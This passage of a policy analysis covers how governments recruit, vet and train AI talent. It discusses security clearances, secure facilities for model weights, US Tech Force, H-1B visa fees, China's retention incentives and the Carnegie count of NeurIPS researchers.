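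This calculation leaves a lot out. A cleared employee can still turn against her employer, and vetting doesn't stop hackers abroad. Also, a researcher whom one country turns away may take her skills to another. Brookings' *Trump's immigration policies may threaten American AI leadership* notes that the administration has put new barriers in front of international students, while other countries have tried to attract talent. Lawfare finds that AI talent isn't a driving consideration in the administration's immigration policy. Fewer foreign students now will mean fewer naturalised citizens for the agencies to clear in ten or fifteen years.

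Based on the numbers, a single strict standard for everyone who works on government AI seems to be a mistake. People who can copy the weights of the best models need very thorough checks, but applying the same checks to everyone else wastes investigators' time and shuts out people the country could use.

### Getting by with fewer clearances

Tiered access gives people only what their task requires. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy recommends clearance standards that vary with the risk. For example, a foreign researcher could write the software that tests a model's knowledge of biological weapons and try it on harmless questions, and a cleared colleague could then run it on the secret ones. This would work for a lot of engineering. It works less well when something goes wrong, because testers often have to read the model's reasoning to learn why it failed, and the researcher who knows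 the software best couldn't see that reasoning.

Another option is to vet permanent residents and citizens of allied countries faster. An ally may be willing to share its own checks on its citizens, and a permanent resident who has spent fifteen years in the United States has plenty of records there. The main obstacle for both groups is the citizenship rule, so faster vetting won't help much unless the government also widens the exceptions. *A Digital Military Talent Initiative for Noncitizen Technologists*, an older proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, recommends changing military eligibility rules and expanding an existing programme so that more foreign technologists could serve. Military service wouldn't suit most senior researchers, but it could attract younger ones.

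AI may speed up background checks. The US clearance agency says it is cutting them from months to hours (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). An official described AI making "little tiny decisions" and passing them up to a person. Agencies shouldn't plan around shorter waits yet, because the background check is only one stage of the clearance process and the claim comes from the agency in charge. There is also a risk that reviewers will approve whatever the system recommends. The agency could measure this by slipping in old cases in which investigators had found a serious problem.

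Secure facilities reduce the number of people who need the strictest vetting. If the weights stay at a protected site and researchers can only send the model questions, most researchers cannot copy it. IFP recommends that defence and intelligence agencies, CAISI and federally funded research centres agree on security guidelines for model weights and test them in a government facility. Trump's memorandum also orders a plan for high-security AI computing centres. According to Horizon, the Department of Energy's national laboratories were the first to host frontier models in classified settings, so they would be a natural place to start.

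Such a site still needs system administrators, guards and cooling engineers whom the government trusts completely, and it takes time to build. It may also frustrate researchers, because someone studying why a model lies might need to examine its weights directly, which the facility is meant to prevent. A good design would let researchers run approved analyses inside the site and take out only the results.

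Companies can also vet their own staff. This may be the most practical way to protect commercial models, because most people who handle the weights work for the companies and will never have a government job. Companies can vet people who aren't citizens, and can do so before they start work. But thorough checks are difficult at a company growing as fast as Anthropic. A company also can't see intelligence files, and it has a commercial reason to overlook doubts about a star researcher.

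The memorandum tries to address the lack of information by offering willing companies threat intelligence, joint exercises in which experts attack their systems, and help with vetting personnel. The vetting could be very useful if the government limits it to the few jobs with real access to the weights. Employees should also have some way to appeal, because a secret warning about a foreign-born engineer could end her career at the company and might rest on nothing more than a cousin's employer. A company that lost good researchers this way would probably stop asking the government for help.

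## What national programmes recruit and train for

Most national AI talent programmes don't yet recruit for the work that automation leaves to people. They recruit software engineers, promising students or well-known scientists, and several have announced much more than they have delivered. The clearest exception is a White House science report from July 2026, which predicts that AI will do much of the thinking in research but has no dedicated funding.

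### Software engineers for the American government

OPM launched Tech Force in December 2025 to bring about 1,000 technologists into federal agencies and, it said, to modernise the federal government. According to LawAI, the programme is mainly for people early in their careers, and private companies help to train them. It had reached about half of its goal by mid-November 2026, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). Kupor, OPM's director, said it was "going really well".

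Tech Force recruited 500 people in under a year, about twice as many as President Biden's AI hiring drive. But many of the experts hired in that drive left during the DOGE cuts in 2025, according to the Atlantic Council. Tech Force places people for only one or two years, so the number who stay on afterwards will matter more than the number hired.

Tech Force has little to do with automated AI research. For example, a young engineer asked to replace an agency's old benefits system will probably have AI agents write most of the code. She may become good at finding their mistakes, but she won't learn to judge whether a comparison between two ways of training a model is fair.

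OPM's wider hiring guidance says agencies must work out where new technology changes how many people they need and in which jobs, according to MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Prioritize Tech Talent in FY 2027 Hiring Plans*. At least 33% of their external hires should also be people early in their careers. This could protect some of the junior posts that technology companies are cutting. But agencies report quarterly on whether they have met their hiring targets, and a recruit counts towards the target whether or not anyone teaches her to work without AI.

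The guidance also recommends CyberAICorps, which gives students scholarships in return for government service. Its predecessor, CyberCorps, has trained more than 5,000 people in cybersecurity since 2002. That is only about 200 a year, but few newer programmes have a comparable record.

The US Department of Labor's AI literacy framework includes "directing AI effectively" and "evaluating outputs". The Atlantic Council explains that directing here means writing good prompts. Automated research needs more advanced skills, despite the similar wording. An office worker who learns to spot errors in an AI summary has gained a useful skill, but would need much more training to judge a training experiment.

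### A White House report that expects AI to do research

In a report to the president titled *Science*, Kratsios (2026) expects AI to help choose research questions, generate hypotheses, design experiments and analyse the results. The report covers all of science, but its view of what people will still have to do is close to what the evidence from AI companies suggests.

The report warns that producing scientific results has become far easier while checking them has not. It proposes relying more on systems than on people, through AI tools that check results, common standards, and infrastructure for continually repeating published work to see whether it holds up. It also proposes rewarding researchers who replicate or disprove influential results, which could help a great deal because checking has low status.

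People also have to choose the problems AI works on. The Genesis Mission, a federal programme launched in November 2025, aims to use AI to double the productivity of American science within a decade. The Department of Energy must identify at least 20 national challenges for it. Kratsios notes that today's AI suits problems with many possible answers, plenty of data and a clear measure of success. On such problems, people contribute judgement mainly by choosing the challenge and the measure.

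The report proposes giving programme officers, who run government grant programmes, more prestige and more say over scientific direction. Of the American programmes, this one comes closest to recruiting research leaders. The job would suit someone who can choose among competing projects, and a government could use it to try out people who have never run a laboratory.

A memorandum attached to the report lists priorities for agencies' 2028 budget requests. It suggests finding talented students through standardised tests such as the SAT, competitions and technical portfolios, with less weight on essays and referrals. Tests and competitions mostly reward people who quickly solve problems that someone else has set, which AI is already very good at, though they are fair in some ways. The memorandum also proposes placements of at least a semester in working laboratories, which look more useful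 because students would see experiments fail.

It also recommends more advanced science programmes for schoolchildren. A 15-year-old who joined one in 2026 might finish a doctorate in about 2038. METR's simple model projects that AI will be doing 99% of AI research tasks six years before then. These programmes can't fix today's shortage of people who can check AI research, though that isn't a reason to stop teaching science to teenagers.

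Neither the report's summary nor its talent priorities mention safety and alignment expertise, a strange gap in a plan that would have AI systems run laboratories and adjust experiments by themselves.

### Paying for skilled trades

The American government has gone beyond making recommendations on skilled trades. It wants more than one million active apprenticeships, and the Department of Labor has moved towards paying employers when they hire and keep apprentices rather than upfront. A 2025 law also lets students use Pell Grants, the main federal grants for students from poorer families, for short job-training courses.

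Paying by results should make it less likely that people train for jobs that don't exist, as some did on Arizona's short chip course. But an employer may collect the payment for an apprentice it would have hired anyway. The policy will therefore produce fewer extra workers than the number of apprentices it subsidises.

States run their own schemes. According to Kratsios, Ohio offered roughly $2 billion in incentives for new chip factories, and a network of 23 colleges there is developing a two-year course for technicians. A chip company has also invested $50 million in Ohio's higher education. The two-year course will not produce engineers, who are harder to find than technicians.

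### Visa rules that work against recruitment

Some US agencies are recruiting, but immigration policy has made it harder for companies to hire researchers and engineers from abroad. The H-1B visa lets an American employer hire a foreign graduate for a specialised job. Congress caps new H-1B visas at 85,000 a year, and employers enter a lottery for them. Universities, nonprofit research organisations and government research bodies are exempt from the cap.

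In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on certain new H-1B petitions. Only 85 applicants from abroad paid it in the first five months, and applications from abroad fell by 87%, according to *Proposed visa fees could top $200K*. A federal judge blocked the fee in June 2026. The fall is one of the few measured results of any policy in this section, but it could exaggerate the long-term effect because some employers may have been waiting for the ruling.

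The Department of Homeland Security then proposed a different fee in *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026), which would add $103,265 to the existing charges for every petition under the cap. Extensions, most changes of employer and all petitions outside the cap would be exempt, according to Mondaq's *Proposed Significant Fee Increase For H-1B Cap Petitions* (2026).

The proposed fee would affect hiring for the five skills very unevenly. It is about what Anthropic spends on one employee in a month. For an electricity company hiring an electrical engineer on the median American salary, it is about 11 months' pay. A university hiring a professor would pay nothing, and METR or a similar nonprofit would probably be exempt too. The fee would therefore do little to keep elite researchers out of the frontier companies, but it could easily stop a start-up or a grid operator from hiring.

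Rules for students may matter more in the long run because many foreign researchers first come to the United States for a higher degree. Courts have stopped several of the new restrictions, according to National Law Review's *Court Vacates DHS Rule Setting Fixed Admission Periods* (2026) and Jackson Lewis' *F-1 Student Visa Rules* (2026). Mondaq's *U.S. Considers New Six-Figure Fees Following Appellate Court Decision* (2026) describes a possible fee for graduates' work permits, and Masuda Funai's *Business Immigration Monthly* (2026) covers a proposal on permanent residence.

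| Measure | Effect on researchers and engineers | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 fee on certain new H-1B petitions | Hits recruits from abroad | Blocked by a court, but the White House extended it to September 2027 |
| $103,265 fee on all H-1B petitions under the cap | Also hits graduates already in the country | Proposed in August 2026 |
| Fixed stays of up to four years for students | Many doctoral students would have to apply for more time | Struck down on 16 November 2026 |
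| Limits on internships for students | Would bar elective internships taken for credit | Suspended on 17 November 2026 |
| $100,000 fee for graduates' work permits | Hits people with new American degrees | Under consideration, according to press reports |
| Longer recruitment tests before permanent residence | Employers must advertise for at least 90 days | Proposed on 17 November 2026 |

Most of these measures are therefore not in force, and further appeals are possible. Even a policy that never takes effect can deter a student choosing where to start a doctorate in 2027, because she has to guess what the rules will be when she finishes.

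The proposal on permanent residence would also abolish a list of shortage occupations whose employers can skip the usual search for American workers. The list now mainly covers nurses and physical therapists, but abolishing it would deprive a later government of an existing way to speed up the admission of other workers, such as chip-packaging engineers.

### China's schools, incentives and exit bans

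China has built its supply of AI talent mostly by educating very large numbers of people. In 2020 it awarded about 1.7 million bachelor's degrees in science and engineering, compared with 500,000 in the United States (凤凰网, *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作*, 2026, a Chinese summary of a Washington Post article). Its AI research workforce grew from under 10,000 in 2015 to 52,000 in 2024 (zhangxinyue, *China Narrows AI Talent Gap With U.S. as Research Enters Engineering Phase*, 2025). The education ministry has also introduced AI lessons at every level of school.

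China's government has added a visa for young foreign scientists and technologists and encourages Chinese citizens who studied abroad to return. VnEconomy's *Trung Quốc áp đảo nguồn nhân lực AI toàn cầu*, which draws on an analysis by The Economist, describes competitive pay, generous research funding and help with housing. It reports that the share of Chinese AI researchers who stayed in the country rose from 30% in 2019 to 68% in 2025, and that the share returning from abroad rose from 12% to 28%.

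Government programmes may not deserve most of the credit for these impressive results. InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026) cites Damien Ma, director of the think tank Carnegie China, who points to strong Chinese AI companies, pay now close to Silicon Valley's, and barriers to entering the United States. The figures don't separate researchers who stay in Beijing because they can't get an American visa from those who stay for a housing grant.

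China's new rules also allow exit bans of months or years, according to InfoCom, for citizens who break export controls in ways that threaten the country's industrial or technological security. This is narrower than a ban on travel by AI researchers. The effect will depend on what officials treat as a breach, because a researcher who moves to a foreign company inevitably takes knowledge with her. Broad enforcement might keep some people in China but give others a reason to leave early or not return.

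These measures do not depend on whether AI does routine research. A visa for young scientists can go to someone who is very good at directing agents or to someone whose only skill is coding experiments that agents already handle.

### Britain, the European Union, Canada and the Emirates

Britain has put most of its specialist effort into AISI. Its other recent measures are mainly about using AI at work and in public services. In January 2026, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology announced that AI fellows would spend a year building open-source tools for the government, including systems for transport maintenance and national security (*Top British AI expertise to help spark renewal of public services*). Meta is providing $1 million for the programme. That would pay for fewer than three people at IFP's estimate of the cost of a CAISI employee, although fellows who keep their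 university salaries cost less.

The British government and its industry partners also want to train 10 million workers in basic AI skills by 2030, and every adult can take the courses free. Reaching that target would add very few people who could check a frontier company's research, because a short course for office workers can't replace years of experience. A £36 million upgrade to the Cambridge supercomputer may do more for researchers, since it will make the machine six times as powerful.

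Interface's *Talent in, Talent out* (2026) reports that politicians in the European Union increasingly call for "sovereign AI", including sovereign talent. The phrase leaves open the important choice of which talent Europe needs. Europe could have enough of its own electricians and chip engineers while relying on American companies for nearly all frontier research, or it could try to build a frontier company, which would require research leaders who have run very large projects.

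Some countries compete for skilled workers by making visas simpler. Canada processes applications from highly skilled workers in two weeks under its Global Skills Strategy, and the United Arab Emirates offers a visa that lets skilled workers sponsor themselves. Speed is an advantage when the work changes within months, but a research director would probably also want computing power and an interesting job before she moved.

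### Which skills the programmes cover

In the table, "funded" means a government pays for people with the skill or for their training. "Named" means the programme mentions or uses the skill without setting aside money to increase its supply. "Absent" means the programme doesn't select or train for the skill, though some recruits may have it.

| Programme | Directing and verifying research | Research leadership | Safety and alignment | Hardware and energy | Cleared personnel |
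|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Tech Force | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Named |
| US science report and 2028 priorities | Named | Named | Absent | Named | Absent |
| US AI literacy framework | Named | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| US apprenticeships and short-course grants | Absent | Absent | Absent | Funded | Absent |
| US AI National Security Strategic Reserve | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Named |
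| CAISI and AISI | Absent | Absent | Funded | Absent | Named |
| British AI fellows | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Named |
| British courses for 10 million workers | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| China's visa for young scientists | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| China's incentives for returning researchers | Absent | Funded | Absent | Absent | Absent |

China's "funded" rating for research leadership is generous. Its incentives include research money, which lets a senior scientist lead a programme, but they also go to people who will never run one. Tech Force is rated "named" for cleared personnel because Defense Daily describes it as supplying software engineers for national security work, some of which requires clearances. It doesn't pay for faster vetting. The British fellows get the same rating because some will build tools for defence and security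 teams.

The AI literacy framework and the science report both name directing and verifying research as a skill, but the framework is about everyday use of AI, while the report is about whether scientific results are true. Neither funds a course that would teach scientists to find errors in AI experiments.

The most obvious gap, in the first column, is that no programme in the table pays to train people to direct or verify automated research, even though companies already report a shortage of people to check AI's work. One reason may be that this job, unlike an electrician's, has no degree, licence or official occupation attached to it, so a ministry can't easily count the people who do it or commission training for more.

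### Counting elite researchers

Governments still often judge their success by counting top researchers. The best-known count is the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026. It covers the 25,677 people who had papers accepted in 2025 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and traces 10,280 of them from first degree to current employer.

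The table shows where these people took their first degrees and where they work. Retention is the share of people with a first degree from a country who now work there. The American figures for first degrees and retention in 2022 come from numbers in the Hindustan Times.

| | Took first degree there | Work there | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2022 | 46% | 27% | 57% |
| China, 2025 | 57% | 41% | 69% |
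| United States, 2022 | about 20% | 46% | about 90% |
| United States, 2025 | 13% | 34% | 89% |

South Korea keeps 77% of its researchers, Europe 60% and India only 10%. The United States still attracts far more people than it loses. For every American-educated researcher in China, there are 30 Chinese-educated ones in the United States, down from 46 in 2022.

The Carnegie Endowment reports a net gain of 2,145 researchers for the United States in 2025 and a net loss of 1,729 for China. These figures match the number of people in the sample who work in each country minus the number who took a first degree there, so they include many moves made years earlier.

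Raw numbers can also be misleading, because Carnegie traced more than three times as many people as in the previous edition. The number with first degrees from China quadrupled, from 1,460 to 5,903, but their share rose by only about a quarter. The number of NeurIPS authors nearly tripled in three years, so the group may be less select than it was, although Carnegie still calls its members the "Navy Seals" of the field.

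The career histories come from OpenReview, the website NeurIPS uses for submissions, where researchers enter their own details (Stan 2026, *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*). Academics have more reason than company staff to keep these profiles up to date. Hindustan Times reports that the sample contains too many academics and too few people from industry. According to the study, this affects the trend for Europe but doesn't change the direction for the United States and China.

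That may be right, but China leads by only about 660 people in the sample. Counting another 1,320 company researchers, three-quarters of them in the United States and a quarter in China, would bring the two countries level. About 15,400 authors are missing from the sample, so it wouldn't take a very large error to have missed that many company researchers.

Digital Science, a research data company, counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, according to 凤凰网. That is a ratio of 3.6 to 1, compared with about 1.2 to 1 in Carnegie's sample. The company also finds that 47% of China's leading AI researchers are still students, compared with 30% in Western countries, so part of China's apparent strength is people who haven't yet chosen where to build a career.

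The larger problem for a government preparing for automated research is that authorship only measures published work. Google was the top institution in 2022 and Peking University is now, but a company can fall in such a ranking simply by publishing less, and DeepMind has been holding back some of its papers. The people who decide which projects get chips at OpenAI may not publish at all, and authorship counts also leave out a careful checker whose main contribution was to stop a bad paper from appearing.

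A country could rise in the ranking because AI agents help its researchers write more papers. The 2025 conference came too early for this to explain much of China's gain, but rankings based on later conferences will be harder to interpret.

Author counts are better at showing how much one country depends on another. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) describes American strength in AI as built on Chinese talent. According to 凤凰网, 15% of the contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 have a degree from a Chinese university. A policy that kept such people out would affect the companies where automation has gone furthest.

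### Buying talent or training it

The United States and China are near opposites in how much they rely on researchers educated abroad. In Carnegie's sample, only 34% of the roughly 3,500 researchers working in the United States took their first degree there, compared with 97% of the roughly 4,100 working in China. The United States has drawn about 2,300 researchers from other countries' universities, and China just over 100.

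Much of the American strategy consists of finishing people's training and then keeping them, so "buying" is a slightly misleading name for it. This is why student visas and graduates' work permits matter so much. A researcher with a first degree from Tsinghua in Beijing and an American doctorate counts as Chinese-educated, even if she learned to do research in the United States. Yang Zhilin, co-founder of the Chinese company Moonshot AI, would likewise appear to be home-grown if the count included him, although he took his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University before returning to China.

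The main advantage of hiring from abroad is that it saves time. If a government needed 20 people to direct public AI research by the end of 2027, it would have to recruit people who can already do it. Experienced researchers also bring knowledge that isn't written down. Kratsios describes a study from the 1970s of laboratories trying to build a new type of laser. None succeeded using published papers alone, and every team that succeeded had spent time with people who had already built one.

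Recruiting from abroad suits research leadership, because a country needs few research leaders and each takes many years to develop. It also suits senior safety specialists, who can start supervising newcomers soon after they arrive.

The strategy is fragile, though. A government can quickly cut off its own supply of recruits, as the American fee shows, and a rival can offer better pay or research funding. Leaders also need computing power, so a small country might do better to spend part of its recruitment budget on chips.

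Training people at home takes longer than recruiting from abroad, and a government has to train far more people than will join the elite, because nobody can identify future top researchers at 18. Applying Carnegie's percentage to all NeurIPS authors suggests that about 14,700 have first degrees from China. That is less than 1% of the science and engineering graduates China produces in a single year, even though these authors graduated over many years.

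The other 99% are still useful, because they include people who can design power systems, run chip factories or move into safety research later. Mass education therefore suits hardware and energy engineering much better than it suits research leadership. Training electricians domestically also makes sense, since a country needs so many of them.

In the United States, at least, people with security clearances mostly have to be citizens. Training citizens is the obvious way to get more of them, but recruiting abroad also helps if the government lets foreign researchers settle and become citizens.

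Finding people to direct and verify AI research takes both recruitment and training. A country could hire a few experienced research directors from abroad and have them teach working scientists at home a one-year course in checking AI experiments. This would be far quicker than starting with schoolchildren and would depend less on visas than recruiting every checker from abroad.

Training also fails if people leave. Only about 40 of the 411 researchers in Carnegie's sample with first degrees from India still work there. India paid for much of their education, and other countries get most of the benefit. Before adding university places, a government in that position would need to find out why its graduates leave.

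Most programmes announce places and money and then report, at best, how many people started, which makes it hard to tell what they achieve. The White House memorandum asks agencies to keep track, over many years, of the people they support, which would be much more useful. An agency could record whether former fellows still work in the country, whether they now direct or check AI research, and how well they find planted errors. It could then compare them with applicants who narrowly missed a place, since talented people often do well without a programme's help.
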